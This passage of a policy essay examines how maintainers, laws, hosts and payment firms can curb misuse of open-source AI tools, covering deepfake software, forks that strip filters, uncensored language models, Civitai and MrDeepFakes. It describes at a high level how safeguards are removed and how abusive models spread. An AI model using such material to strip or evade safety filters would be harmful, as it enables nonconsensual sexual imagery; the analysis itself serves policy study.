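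### What one deepfake project was willing to do

The closest look at persuasion is *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022), an interview study of 11 people who developed, moderated or used one open-source face-swapping tool. The project's leaders ought to have been easy to persuade, because they had published a statement against making sexual images of people without their consent and banned anyone who discussed sexual content in their chat rooms.

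The leaders had considered a filter that would refuse sexual content and a watermark that would mark every video as fake, but they built neither. One of the 11, the developer whom Stack Overflow quoted as saying that he could not stop people, argued that anyone can read the code, find the safeguard and "just rip it out again". Others thought that forcing a filter on users would be an invasion of their computers. Several argued against doing anything because face-swapping would spread regardless and holding back would only delay it. But a delay matters to the people who would otherwise become victims in the meantime.

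One participant disagreed. He said that people who make abusive images don't care how the software works and "just want the end result", so a built-in restriction would stop many of them, though it wouldn't stop very good programmers.

The leaders did ban people who asked for advice on making sexual images. Face-swapping took skill at the time, so that advice was valuable. One leader called this the best control they had, but admitted that people with such plans wouldn't mention them. Another sometimes learned of pornographic uses from the software's automatic crash reports. He ignored those uses because the reports helped him fix bugs. He could have banned the users, so the project's inability to limit misuse was at least partly a matter of priorities. Refusing to give advice also matters less as the software gets easier to use.

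Outside pressure had more visible effects than conscience did. Google had removed the project from its search results, GitHub had put its page behind a login, and Discord had banned some of its members. One leader then deleted sexual images from old discussions and adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub had made a condition for lifting the login requirement. The leaders thought the restrictions were unfair, because a rival project, whose description fits DeepFaceLab, sent its users to a pornographic site for technical support and apparently faced no such restrictions.

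Widder and colleagues did not measure misuse, so their study cannot show whether the bans reduced it. They chose the project because its members were unusually willing to discuss ethics, and they relied on what participants said about themselves. All 11 participants were men, while the people depicted in sexual deepfakes are overwhelmingly women, which may have affected which harms the group found tolerable. One participant thought it acceptable to make such images without consent as long as nobody else saw them.

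### When a fork removes the safeguard

Filters can be removed, but one leader had a stronger objection. He said that if the project added a filter, everyone would move to a fork without it, which would also lack the project's rules and moderators. In that case, the filter would increase misuse.

Whether he was right depends on two numbers. One is the share of misusers who move to the fork. The other is how much each of them misuses the tool there, compared with before, since other users of the fork may be happy to help. If the filter fully stops everyone who stays, and the fork attracts no new misusers, then:

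**Misuse after the filter ÷ misuse before = share who move × misuse per person in the fork relative to before**

Suppose 20% move and each of them then makes twice as many abusive images. Misuse falls to 0.2 × 2, or 40% of what it was. With 20% moving, each would have to make more than five times as many images for the filter to increase misuse. The leader assumed that everybody would move, in which case any increase in images per person would increase misuse. Nobody seems to have measured what share of users move or how many more images they make afterward.

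The share of users who move to an unfiltered fork probably depends on how easy the fork is to find, and hardly at all on how difficult the filter is to remove, because only one person has to remove it. If that person publishes the result with a simple installer, the casual users whom the dissenting participant had in mind need no skill. A filter might therefore last on an obscure tool, because nobody bothers to make an unfiltered version, but might survive only days on a popular one.

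Legitimate users can also move to a fork. If a filter blocks 2% of harmless videos and a project's users make 100,000 of them a month, it will wrongly block 2,000 a month. Some of the people this annoys write code for the project, and a fork that gains its contributors will soon be the better tool, as happened with XFree86 after its licence changed.

Leaving out a feature is harder for a fork to undo than adding a check, because the fork has to write what is missing. One contributor to the face-swapping tool suspected that its leaders kept it difficult on purpose to put off people with bad intentions. But another developer of the tool said his whole aim was to make the technology as accessible as possible. If the contributor was right, the difficulty would be a safeguard that nobody could remove with a single edit. Coding agents make missing features easier to write, so the advantage of leaving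 them out is shrinking.

### Licences that forbid harmful uses

A maintainer can also put the prohibition in the licence. Widder and colleagues describe the Ethical Source movement, whose members want developers to be able to decide what their work is used for, and recommend research on whether such licences have any effect.

The face-swapping project shows why the choice of licence has to come early. Its leaders said that their licence, the GPL, prevented them from restricting use, though one leader who complained about this had helped choose it. The GPL lets anyone who receives the code remove extra restrictions added to its terms. To change the licence, the leaders would have had to get the agreement of many past contributors, some of them anonymous, or rewrite the software from scratch. A moderator thought that leaving open source would "kill the project", because fewer people would contribute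 for free.

The image model Stable Diffusion was publicly released in August 2022 under a licence that prohibited harassing people and exploiting minors, among other things, and required anyone who passed on an altered version to keep those terms. Ding and colleagues describe tens of thousands of model variants for sexual images, many of which were nevertheless built on Stable Diffusion. The licence may have deterred companies with legal departments, but there is no sign that it deterred the people who made those variants.

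A use restriction can still be useful, because the copyright owner may be able to ask a host to remove the copy of anyone who breaks the terms. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* notes that Hugging Face promoted licensing as a way to govern models, and calls the moderation practices built on it "creative but potentially unsustainable". The copyright owner would have to look for the copies, and a volunteer is unlikely to do that for long.

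### Hiring the maintainer

In 2026 companies hired the developers of two widely used open-source AI projects. On 20 February ggml.ai, the small company behind llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers, joined Hugging Face. Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp in March 2023 with a note that he had "hacked" it together in an evening. Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, finds it hard to overstate his influence. Gerganov's team kept control of the project's technical direction. A few days earlier OpenAI had hired Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on a person's own computer and acts through their accounts. OpenClaw was to move to a foundation with OpenAI's support.

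An employer can pay for security reviews, give regulators a point of contact, and influence the software's defaults. But there is no public evidence that either company hired these developers to limit misuse, or that misuse fell afterwards. Both projects remain open source, so users who dislike a new default can fork them. OpenClaw's developer joined OpenAI while the project moved to the foundation, so the person with the most influence over it now has another job.

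A government or charity could try to hire the developer of a tool that people mainly misuse, so that the tool loses its best programmer. This would be cheaper than a prosecution and would need no new law. But like any agreement with one person, it would not stop others from developing forks. If people learned that writing a notorious tool can lead to a paid job, more of them might write one.

### Forcing developers to stop: youtube-dl and the emulators

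The clearest examples of compulsion involve copyright. The tools were not AI tools, but they had public code, one or a few maintainers, and both legal and illegal uses.

youtube-dl saves videos from YouTube and other sites. On 23 October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America, which represents record companies, sent GitHub a notice demanding its removal. The association relied on a US law against tools for getting around copy protection, and pointed out that the project's own tests used copyrighted music videos. GitHub took down the repository and 17 forks. Angry users posted many new copies. The maintainers removed the offending tests, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued on their behalf that the program broke no protection. GitHub restored the repository on 16 November, after 24 days, and set aside a million dollars to defend developers against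 such claims.

One of the developers Widder and colleagues interviewed remembered this case as proof that restricting access backfires. The publicity did lead to more copies, but the maintainers also changed the project slightly in response to the notice. In the following years, many users switched to a fork called yt-dlp because its developers updated it more often. By then the original project was legally safe and had been back online for months, so the takedown can explain little of the switch.

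In February 2024, Nintendo sued the company behind Yuzu, a program that lets people play Nintendo Switch games on a computer. It argued that the program's main purpose was to get around copy protection. About a week later the company agreed to pay $2.4 million, stop development and take down the code. Yuzu's developers were easy to sue because they had formed a US company and, according to Nintendo, received almost $30,000 a month from supporters. But other programmers published forks within days, and that spring GitHub removed more than 8,500 copies at Nintendo's request.

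Ryujinx, the other leading Switch emulator, ended in October 2024 without a lawsuit. Nintendo contacted its main developer and offered an agreement to stop work on it, and the project disappeared from GitHub. Its forks have continued too.

Nintendo removed both experienced teams in about seven months, but people could still play Switch games on a computer. There seem to be no published figures on how many users gave up or how far the forks fell behind. Nintendo was an unusually effective enforcer because it owned the games, had a great deal of money at stake and could pay people to search for copies for years. A woman whose classmates have made a fake nude photograph of her has none of these advantages.

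The copyright cases also depended on an unusual kind of law. Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act bans supplying a tool, regardless of how anyone uses it, if its main purpose is to get around copy protection, if it has little other commercial use, or if the supplier markets it for that purpose. Few laws treat AI tools this way, though some recent ones come close.

### Prosecuting developers: Tornado Cash

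Tornado Cash is a cryptocurrency "mixer" that hides the link between the account a user pays in from and the account they withdraw to. Its three founders put its core programs on a blockchain in a form that nobody, including themselves, could later change. Some users wanted privacy, while others were thieves, including North Korea's Lazarus Group.

A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev, a founder of Tornado Cash, of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. According to the court's summary, *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (Rechtspraak, 2024), Pertsev argued that users were responsible for what they did and that the tool's design made it impossible for him to prevent abuse. The judges replied that the founders had chosen that design, and that if Pertsev had wanted to be able to act against abuse,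 he "should have built it in". He had discussed thefts in chat groups and kept developing the tool, each time making it better at hiding people.

In the American case, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, another founder, in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. The jury could not agree on two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to break sanctions, according to Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025). Prosecutors can therefore retry those charges. In *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, stressed that Storm and his partners had paid for the infrastructure, promoted the service and taken out more than $12 million in profits. It presented them as running a business, with writing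 the code only one part of it.

Pertsev is appealing. The DeFi Education Fund, which lobbies for cryptocurrency developers, reports in *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026) that he left pre-trial detention in early 2025 to prepare his appeal, and that the court has not announced a date. The moderator of a panel on the case hoped for 2027. Pertsev's lawyer, Judith de Boer, said at the same event that people still use Tornado Cash's programs. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, but an appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had no power to sanction programs that nobody could own or control, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

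| Case | What forced the developers | What happened to them | What happened to the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| youtube-dl, 2020 | Takedown notice to GitHub | Lost their repository for 24 days | Restored, later overtaken by a fork |
| Yuzu, 2024 | Lawsuit and settlement | Paid $2.4 million and stopped | Forks continued |
| Ryujinx, 2024 | Private agreement | Stopped | Forks continued |
| Tornado Cash, Netherlands | Prosecution | Prison sentence, under appeal | Still in use |
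| Tornado Cash, United States | Prosecution and sanctions | One founder convicted on one of three charges | Still in use; sanctions lifted |

The American reasoning would not easily apply to most AI tools, because a person who puts a free program on GitHub transmits no money and takes no share of what users earn. The reasoning fits a paid nudification website much better, where the operator runs the servers and collects the fees.

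The Dutch reasoning could extend to AI, and a court could say that the developer of an image generator should have built in a filter. A filter in Tornado Cash would have been permanent because nobody can change the published programs, and a rival without the filter would have started with few users, which would have made it a poor way to hide transactions. But anyone can delete a filter from an image generator on their own computer and lose nothing. Developers could keep the kind of control the Dutch judges wanted only over AI tools that run on the developers' own servers. If courts applied this rule to AI, developers would have a reason to move their tools there, where they could also see everything that legitimate users did.

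### What the law says about tool developers

The EU's AI Act mostly leaves open-source developers alone. It exempts AI systems released under a free and open-source licence, unless they are high-risk, fall under its list of banned practices or have to meet its transparency rules. Suppliers of free, open-source tools and components also don't need the written agreements that other suppliers must make with companies that build high-risk systems. These exemptions help, for example, a developer whose library ends up in a hospital's software.

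In 2026 EU legislators agreed to extend the AI Act's bans to systems that make child abuse images or sexual images of people without their consent. An open-source licence therefore does not exempt a nudification tool. But the Act's main duties fall on those who place a system on the market, which it defines as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. A free product can count as commercial, though a hobbyist who gives away code and earns nothing from it probably falls outside the definition.

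The Act's transparency rules require providers to mark AI-generated images as artificial, and open-source generators are not exempt. Ding and Suresh argue that these marks do little for the people shown in sexual images. Many such images are already visibly fake, and some are labeled as fake. They cite a study in which the public judged pornographic deepfakes just as wrong when they were labeled fictional. The watermark that the face-swapping project rejected would have been useful mainly against political fakes and fraud.

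The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, targets the tools directly. It creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to generate child sexual abuse images, with a sentence of up to five years in prison. The word "adapted" covers people who alter a general-purpose model. In December 2025 the government said it would also ban nudification tools.

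In the United States the rules depend on the state. Since July 2025 it has been a felony in Tennessee to knowingly produce, possess or distribute software specifically designed to make child abuse images with AI. Since January 2026, Texas has banned developing or distributing AI systems with the "sole intent" of producing such images or unlawful sexual deepfakes. Almost any dual-use tool would escape the Texas law, because its developer can point to another purpose. Nearly 50 state laws deal with intimate deepfakes in some way, according to Ding and colleagues, but several that criminalize creating them don't make clear whether the creator is the user, the company behind the app or, conceivably, the developer of the model.

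American developers also have a constitutional argument. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption programs, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. A state could probably use the same argument to defend a narrow ban on nudification software, but it would be much harder to defend a law against publishing research code that might help somebody remove a model's safeguards.

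### The case for holding developers responsible

Some tools have no legitimate use worth protecting. Ding and Suresh object to regulation based on the assumption that the technology is trustworthy and the user is malicious, because in nudification software "the *technology itself* is malicious". The software turns a photograph of a person into a fake nude. A developer who writes such a program, advertises it and answers customers' questions contributes more to the harm than any one customer does. Prosecuting users one at a time also puts the burden on victims, who first have to find out who made the image.

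Courts already judge suppliers by their purpose in other fields. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the US Supreme Court held that a file-sharing company could be liable for its users' copyright infringement because it had encouraged them to infringe. Knowing that some users did so would not have been enough. By that standard, a developer who sends users to a pornographic forum for support would be more exposed to liability than one who bans users for asking about pornographic uses.

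The threat of punishment may also work best before a tool exists, when nobody has a copy to fork. The difficulty is that it takes only one person to publish. If *k* programmers could write the tool and the law independently deters each with probability *d*, then:

**Chance that nobody publishes = dᵏ**

If a law has an independent 90% chance of deterring each of ten capable programmers, the chance that none of them publishes the tool is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the law has only a 50% chance of deterring each one, the chance that nobody publishes falls to about 0.1%. Deterrence is therefore more promising for tools that need rare expertise, and coding agents are increasing the number of people who could write most other tools. Even if someone does publish, the law may delay the tool's release.

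### The case against

The strongest objection is that developers can't control what strangers do, and that a law which ignores this will punish useful work. De Boer, Pertsev's lawyer, asked whether the police storm a car maker's office when somebody uses its car to flee a robbery. The comparison fits Tornado Cash poorly, since the Dutch judges had found that it was not a legitimate tool that criminals happened to abuse. But it fits most developers of dual-use tools well, including those who make face-swapping programs, which are much closer to cars than to nudification websites.

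On the same panel, the human rights lawyer Bota Jardemalie, who has asylum because Kazakhstan pursued her, said that activists depend on privacy tools as financial rules tighten. André Omietanski of the company Aztec Labs warned that start-ups would avoid the EU. The event was in effect a defence panel, and the report of it mentions no prosecutor. Nobody seems to have counted the projects that developers abandoned, or never started, out of fear of prosecution. Such a count would be hard, but a survey of maintainers before and after a new law would be a start.

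Security researchers have long made a version of this argument, and in 2024 the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, endorsed it. Its post *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons* states that most security experts think open tools help defenders more than attackers, who will often get tools anyway. The post gives no figures and is older than Heretic, but its reasoning is still sound for software that finds weaknesses, since a defender who finds a weakness can fix it.

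That reasoning does not extend to sexual images, because a woman gains no protection from having a program that can make fake nudes of her. Some participants in the face-swapping study disagreed, saying that more deepfakes would teach the public to distrust videos. Distrust may help against forged news, but it doesn't help someone whose classmates pass around an image they all know is fake. CISA did not defend these uses. For intimate images, it suggested filtering the training data of widely distributed models and supporting victims, and it conceded that malicious users would get around many protections.

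Liability also falls on whoever is easiest to find. Programmers who expect trouble can work under another name, as some of those who improved the first deepfake code did, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces*. A prosecutor will first reach the volunteer who uses a real name, publishes a policy against abuse and answers emails. If that volunteer stops maintaining the tool, its users move to one whose maintainer has no policy. Suppose ten equally good tools each account for a tenth of the misuse, and a new law stops the six whose maintainers can be identified. If all their users switch to the other four, the law prevents no misuse. If half switch and the rest stop, it prevents 30%.

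Some of the substitutes are commercial products. In December 2025, X users made thousands of sexualised images of women and girls with Grok, a large company's chatbot. While a product like that is available, persuading one maintainer to add a filter, or prosecuting them, will do little for victims.

A narrow offence avoids most of these problems. If it covers only people who build or promote a tool for abuse, maintainers with an honest purpose face little legal risk, and researchers can keep publishing. Exemptions for authorised testing would also help, because somebody has to check whether models can produce illegal images. But the offence won't cover most dual-use tools, because their developers know about the misuse and don't encourage it. That leaves persuasion for those tools, and the one project that researchers have studied closely changed its behaviour when GitHub required it to.

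## Do hosts, registries and payment firms have more control than maintainers?

GitHub could make the face-swapping project adopt a code of conduct because it controlled the page where people found the software. Unlike a maintainer, a host can also take down other people's copies, as GitHub did with forks of youtube-dl in 2020. How much this power reduces misuse depends on how many would-be misusers give up when the copy they know about disappears.

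### Repackaged language models

10a Labs claims that redistributors are the "narrowest point" in the supply of uncensored models. The firm searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that people use to label such models, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and collected everything that 15 prolific producers had published. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 repositories and rejected 5,367 as irrelevant. Nearly all of the rest were originals (3,471) or repackaged copies (8,164).

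Nobody checked a sample of these GPT-5 decisions, but the model has been fairly accurate at a similar task. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) used it to classify 28,948 image models by the harmful uses they advertised, and it was right about 90% of the time on 500 models that two people labelled by hand. A similar error rate would change 10a Labs's totals, but probably not its finding that a few accounts make most of the copies.

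An earlier count found the same concentration. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) identified 8,608 repositories of modified language models on Hugging Face, from 1,303 accounts, as of 9 September 2025. Its total is not directly comparable with the 10a Labs total, because Sokhansanj did not separate originals from copies and used search terms such as "roleplay" that may also catch ordinary models. But the same account led both counts, with 18.5% of the repositories in Sokhansanj's data and, from its copies alone, 23.5% of those that 10a Labs kept.

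Sokhansanj also counted downloads, which are a closer measure of use than the number of copies. The top 20 accounts had 85.8% of 43 million downloads, and the top five had 60.6%. Compressed copies, the kind that redistributors make, were 47.5% of repositories. Sokhansanj's figure for their share of downloads, 10.1% or about 4.4 million, is probably much too low. Sokhansanj inferred compression from labels and counted unlabelled models as uncompressed, and the leading redistributor alone had more than 9.2 million downloads. If the 10.1% were right, it would undermine the case for acting against redistributors.

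After 10a Labs finished collecting its data, the second-largest redistributor, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs does not say whether Hugging Face closed the account or the owner left. It reports that copies of the models still exist elsewhere, and uses the case to argue that action against producers achieves little. But this account was a redistributor, so the case is some evidence against 10a Labs's claim that action against redistributors would work.

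How much this matters is unclear, because 10a Labs did not count how many of the 936 models had another copy. On average, losing the account would reduce the supply from 2.4 copies per original to 2.1. If all three leading accounts vanished, 3,959 copies would remain, still more than one per original. But some models had been repackaged by only one account, and losing that account would make them harder to run until somebody repackaged them again. That would probably not take long, because the originals would still be online, and the largest account uses a partly automated process and takes requests from the public.

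Three accounts may make half the copies only because the work is dull and nobody else needs to do it. Sokhansanj describes another popular redistributor who had become less active by 2025, and the number of uncensored models kept growing. The disappearance of the 936 copies may still have deterred people who knew only that account. Comparing downloads of the affected models before and after the disappearance would show whether it did.

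### What a registry offers by default

Ollama may have more influence than any redistributor, because it decides which models a developer can install without searching. 10a Labs attributes the growth in applications built on uncensored models to Ollama's registry rather than to the supply of models. Uploads of such models did not peak until early 2026, at 879 to 1,077 a month, after the number of applications had begun to grow.

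The timing fits, but it is weak evidence. 10a Labs gives no measure of Ollama's growth, and it does not compare the new applications with new GitHub projects in general. AI coding tools were making software easier to write in 2025, so applications of all kinds may have multiplied. The number of applications that mention Ollama, or run on one family of models that Ollama offers by default, is better evidence.

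If Ollama dropped that model family, developers starting a new project might choose a model that still refuses harmful requests because it was the one available. Anyone who wanted the dropped models could get the same files from Hugging Face, and programs already installed would keep working. Ollama's control is therefore mostly over people with no strong preference. Dropping the family would do less to stop the quarter of applications that 10a Labs classed as explicitly malicious, because their developers need a model that doesn't refuse.

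A company that runs models on its own servers has much more control, because users never receive the files. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among the 529 offered by OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. Other companies do sell access to uncensored models. Venice.ai commissioned its own and sells access to it, but redistributors have published 73 repackaged copies, which Venice.ai could not withdraw even if it ended its service.

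### How payment firms changed Civitai

Civitai, a site for sharing image models, was until 2025 the main public source of models that imitate real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models tagged "celebrity" there at the end of 2024. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and each model can produce any number of images of its subject. The paper examined about 2,000 models of real people on Civitai and Hugging Face in more detail, and 96% imitated women. The "celebrities" included a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

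Civitai's rules at the time banned suggestive pictures of real people, but only on the site. They did not ban a model that could make such pictures once downloaded, as long as its page showed none.

Pressure from payment firms led Civitai to change its content rules within weeks. In April 2025 it banned content depicting incest and self-harm, stopped people from earning money with content that showed real people, and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Its card processor was not satisfied, and 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that card payments would stop on 23 May. Civitai also banned models of real people that month. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited both payment firms and new laws, so payment firms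 may not have been the only cause.

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people under the new rule. Users had organised on the chat service Discord to save them, and by July more than 5,000 were on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is at most about a tenth of what Civitai deleted. However, users were still saving models and had probably started with the most popular, so the saved models may account for more than a tenth of use. Wagner and Cetinic (2025) also point out in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* that the ban cannot remove copies people had already downloaded.

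The best sign that the ban had a lasting effect comes from Wang and colleagues, who searched eight model-sharing sites, with data up to the end of May 2026, and found 935 models that openly offered to imitate real people. Hawkins and colleagues had found 34,439 on one site 17 months earlier. The ratio is inexact because Hawkins and colleagues collected everything with a certain tag, whereas Wang and colleagues used search terms that would miss a model whose page does not state its purpose. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) think that sites, particularly Civitai, still host a substantial number of models designed for abuse. Their data include a May 2026 search for coded terms, which suggests that many of these models are now hidden and so less useful to people who would have found them by typing a name.

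Wang and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion from an archive site that indexes models from other hosts and publishes no content rules. On 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai's first rule change, the archive added a batch of Civitai models that made up almost half of that month's harmful models in their data. They call this a mass migration. But every harmful model they found on the archive came from another host, so the archive's own software could equally have copied the batch from Civitai. They also found that the number of new harmful models on Civitai barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May. But most of the models they count as harmful did not break Civitai's rules. Their largest category, sexualised poses, covers 17,499 of the 23,947 models, and only three of the seven sites with written rules restrict it.

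Wang and colleagues estimate that about 12% of the harmful models they found had already been banned by their original host but could still be reached through the archive. But the archive stores much of its material on Hugging Face, where they traced 3,820 model files to only 424 accounts. Hugging Face could delete those files and find unaltered copies by their digital fingerprints, which is how 404 Media's reporter matched the re-uploaded models to the deleted ones. A mainstream company therefore has considerable power over a site that has no rules of its own. 404 Media asked Hugging Face what it planned to do and got no answer.

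### The closing of MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes closed in early May 2025. In a notice quoted in Turner's *Notorious Deepfake Porn Site Mr. Deepfakes Shuts Down for Good*, the site blamed a loss of data and the departure of a "critical service provider", and said, "We will not be relaunching." The provider's identity and its reason for leaving are not public. The US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, a week before the site closed.

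Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tested whether the two events reduced the sharing of sexual deepfakes elsewhere. They counted weekly posts on 4chan and two other large sites, which they do not name, from November 2024 to September 2025. They compared each sexual deepfake section with a mix of other pornographic sections on the same site, weighted to match the deepfake section's activity before the House vote. They estimated the effect from any gap that opened between the two afterwards.

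Most of the gaps were in the wrong direction, with more activity than in the comparisons. One unnamed site's deepfake section had on average 737 more posts a week than its comparison, and 111 more newly active contributors. The other unnamed site's section for AI-generated images had 103 more posts a week, and 4chan's board for sexual requests had about 3,300 more. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro sampled 1,000 requests on the 4chan board and found that 86% asked for a sexual fake, often of a girlfriend, colleague or classmate.

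They conclude that activity moved to other sites and did not shrink. The claim that it did not shrink is well supported for the sites they studied, but the claim that it moved is less certain. MrDeepFakes had received about 48,700 posts with media in its seven years, or roughly 134 a week. Its rate at the end was probably higher, but one site's gain of 737 posts a week is still too large to have come mostly from former MrDeepFakes users. Better AI tools could explain much of the increase, because they would have raised activity in the deepfake sections but perhaps not in the ordinary pornographic sections used for comparison. On the site that gained 737 posts a week, the gap between the two kinds of section started to open in March, before either event. An outage had also taken 4chan offline for most of the two weeks before the vote.

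The study cannot separate the effects of the House vote from those of the closure, and its data end before the Act's duties for platforms took effect. It is still useful evidence that closing the best-known site is not enough.

### Eleven places to intervene

Ding and colleagues map the technology behind nonconsensual AI-generated sexual images, sorting 11 kinds of technology into five roles. The examples in the last column are all cases in which a company refused or restricted a service.

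| Role | Kinds of technology | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets; AI models; websites and programs that let people use the models | X limited image-making with its chatbot Grok to paying users (January 2026) |
| Distribution | Sites and channels where people post images | Reddit closed its deepfake forum (2018) |
| Discovery | Communities that help beginners; search engines; advertising platforms; app stores | Apple and Google removed dozens of "nudify" apps (2026) |
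| Infrastructure | Code and model hosts; service providers such as cloud companies | A provider cut off MrDeepFakes (2025) |
| Payment | Card networks and other payment companies | Civitai's card processor left (2025) |

The map helps explain why removals so often lead to migration. Each company controls one route, and people who lose it need only find another that does the same job. X restricted image-making by the chatbot in users' replies, but the same feature remained free in Grok's app and on its website. When Reddit closed its forum, users lost a meeting place but kept the software and their contacts with each other. MrDeepFakes opened about a week later.

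How easily something can move elsewhere also depends on what it is. A model file is easy to copy, and the archivists built a search page that finds a model's new address from its old Civitai one. A community is harder to move because it has to persuade its members to follow. A website that charges to undress people in photographs needs hosting, advertising and a way to take payments all at once, so there are more ways to stop it.

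Some of these routes also depend on very few companies. An audit that Ding and colleagues cite covered 85 websites that make fake nudes from photographs. Amazon and Cloudflare hosted or delivered content for 62 of them, and 53 let users sign in with a Google account. If Amazon and Cloudflare both withdrew, most of the sites would have to find new suppliers in the same week. Nobody seems to have tried this, so it is unknown how long the sites would take to recover.

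A company can be less willing to act against tools it profits from. Ding and colleagues cite an investigation that found 55 apps for making sexual deepfakes in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. The apps had taken in $117 million, and the stores keep a share. Both companies removed dozens of them after press coverage. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked payment firms to drop sellers of sexual deepfakes and of the tools for making them.

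Nobody has traced which open-source tools and models the "nudify" services depend on. The services do not say which models they run, so researchers cannot tell how many would break if a particular tool or model disappeared from its host. Payment firms have even less control over the maintainers of open-source tools, who usually charge nothing.

### What the rules say now

GitHub forbids projects that are designed to make sexual images of people without their consent, or that encourage people to make them. It allows general image software that somebody could misuse this way. It also allows security research, including working attack code, unless someone uses GitHub itself to carry out an attack. A tool's purpose and the way its maintainer describes it therefore matter more than what it can do.

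Hugging Face forbids sexual content made without the consent of the people it shows, and sexual content involving minors. It allows adult sexual content and labels some of it. Accounts differ on whether its rules allow models that merely imitate a real person. Hawkins and colleagues quoted a rule against content published without the explicit consent of the people represented, and thought that the models they found there probably broke it. A few months later, 404 Media read the policy and found no explicit ban on such models. Wang and colleagues list Hugging Face among the sites that prohibit or restrict them.

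Neither company seems to ban uncensored language models as such. Hugging Face hosts thousands whose names identify them as uncensored. None of the harmful categories that Wang and colleagues compiled from the rules of seven image-model sites covers the removal of a model's safeguards. Hosts could probably do more about Heretic and its forks than any maintainer can, but they would first have to decide that such a tool breaks a rule.

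Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required sites that mainly carry their users' posts to remove an intimate image, real or AI-generated, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties.

The Act covers images and videos, but not the software or models that produce them. It lets a woman demand that a site delete a fake nude of her, but not that Hugging Face delete the model that made it, even though the model can make another in seconds.

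State laws do little to fill this gap. Of the 63 that Ding and colleagues read, only five explicitly addressed technology companies or developers. Two of the five, in California and New York, concern sites that carry the images. In May 2026 Minnesota went further and banned anyone who controls a website, program or other service from letting users make fake nudes with it. Ding and colleagues think this law mainly targets the services people use and does not cover models. Courts would have to decide whether a host "controls" a program that a stranger uploaded to it.

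### The costs of acting through hosts

Hosts that remove material in bulk will remove some of the wrong material. If Hugging Face had deleted everything that 10a Labs's search found, about 30% of it would have been irrelevant, by GPT-5's judgement. With a classifier as good as the one Wang and colleagues tested, about one in eight items labelled harmful would still be labelled wrongly. Closing whole accounts is less precise. The third-largest redistributor of uncensored models has converted more than 26,000 models, and 10a Labs counted 364 uncensored copies among them. Even Civitai's ban on models of real people removed some with an innocent use, such as two that imitated Vladimir Putin, which 404 Media notes somebody might want for satire.

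Some uploaders already exploit automated removal. Wang and colleagues found four developers who filled the descriptions of 12 harmful models with politically sensitive Chinese phrases. If someone re-uploads one of these models to a site that censors such phrases, the site's filter may delete the copy.

The Take It Down Act gives platforms a reason to remove too much. A site can face a penalty for leaving up an image it should have removed, but the Act protects it if it removes a lawful one in good faith. The Act also has no procedure for the person who posted the image to object. Platforms have 48 hours to decide, so a cautious company will usually delete the image.

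Payment firms' decisions are harder to challenge than hosts' decisions. The youtube-dl maintainers could argue with GitHub and got their repository back, whereas Civitai's users had no contract with its card processor and nobody there to appeal to. In July 2025 Tensor.Art, another site for sharing image models, "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models for the same reason, and 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* described payment processors as the "ultimate arbiter" of what stays easily available. EU law requires hosts to give users reasons for removing their content, and larger platforms to offer a way to complain, but these rules don't cover a card network that threatens the host. People who welcomed payment firms' action against sexual deepfakes may be less pleased when the same firms object to lawful art or unpopular politics.

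Removal can also push activity to hosts that regulators can't easily reach. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro compare the deepfake sites with sex advertising in 2018, when two large American sites closed after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. Within months, advertisements and visitors increased on sites outside US jurisdiction. But foreign hosts are not always more permissive. ModelScope, a Chinese site, hosted only 20 of the 23,947 harmful image models that Wang and colleagues found, and Sokhansanj notes that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models there.

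Abuse can also become harder to see when models move from one mainstream host to another. Hawkins and colleagues could count models of real people on Civitai because users tagged them openly. The people who saved those models on Hugging Face gave them names such as "Test model", so a woman who searches the site for her own name will not find the model that imitates her.

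## Which policies make dependence on a few maintainers safer?

Most software with a single maintainer does little harm, so policy usually aims to keep it working and out of attackers' control. The main proposals differ in which failures they address and in how much they require of volunteers, who can quit in response.

### Stronger logins

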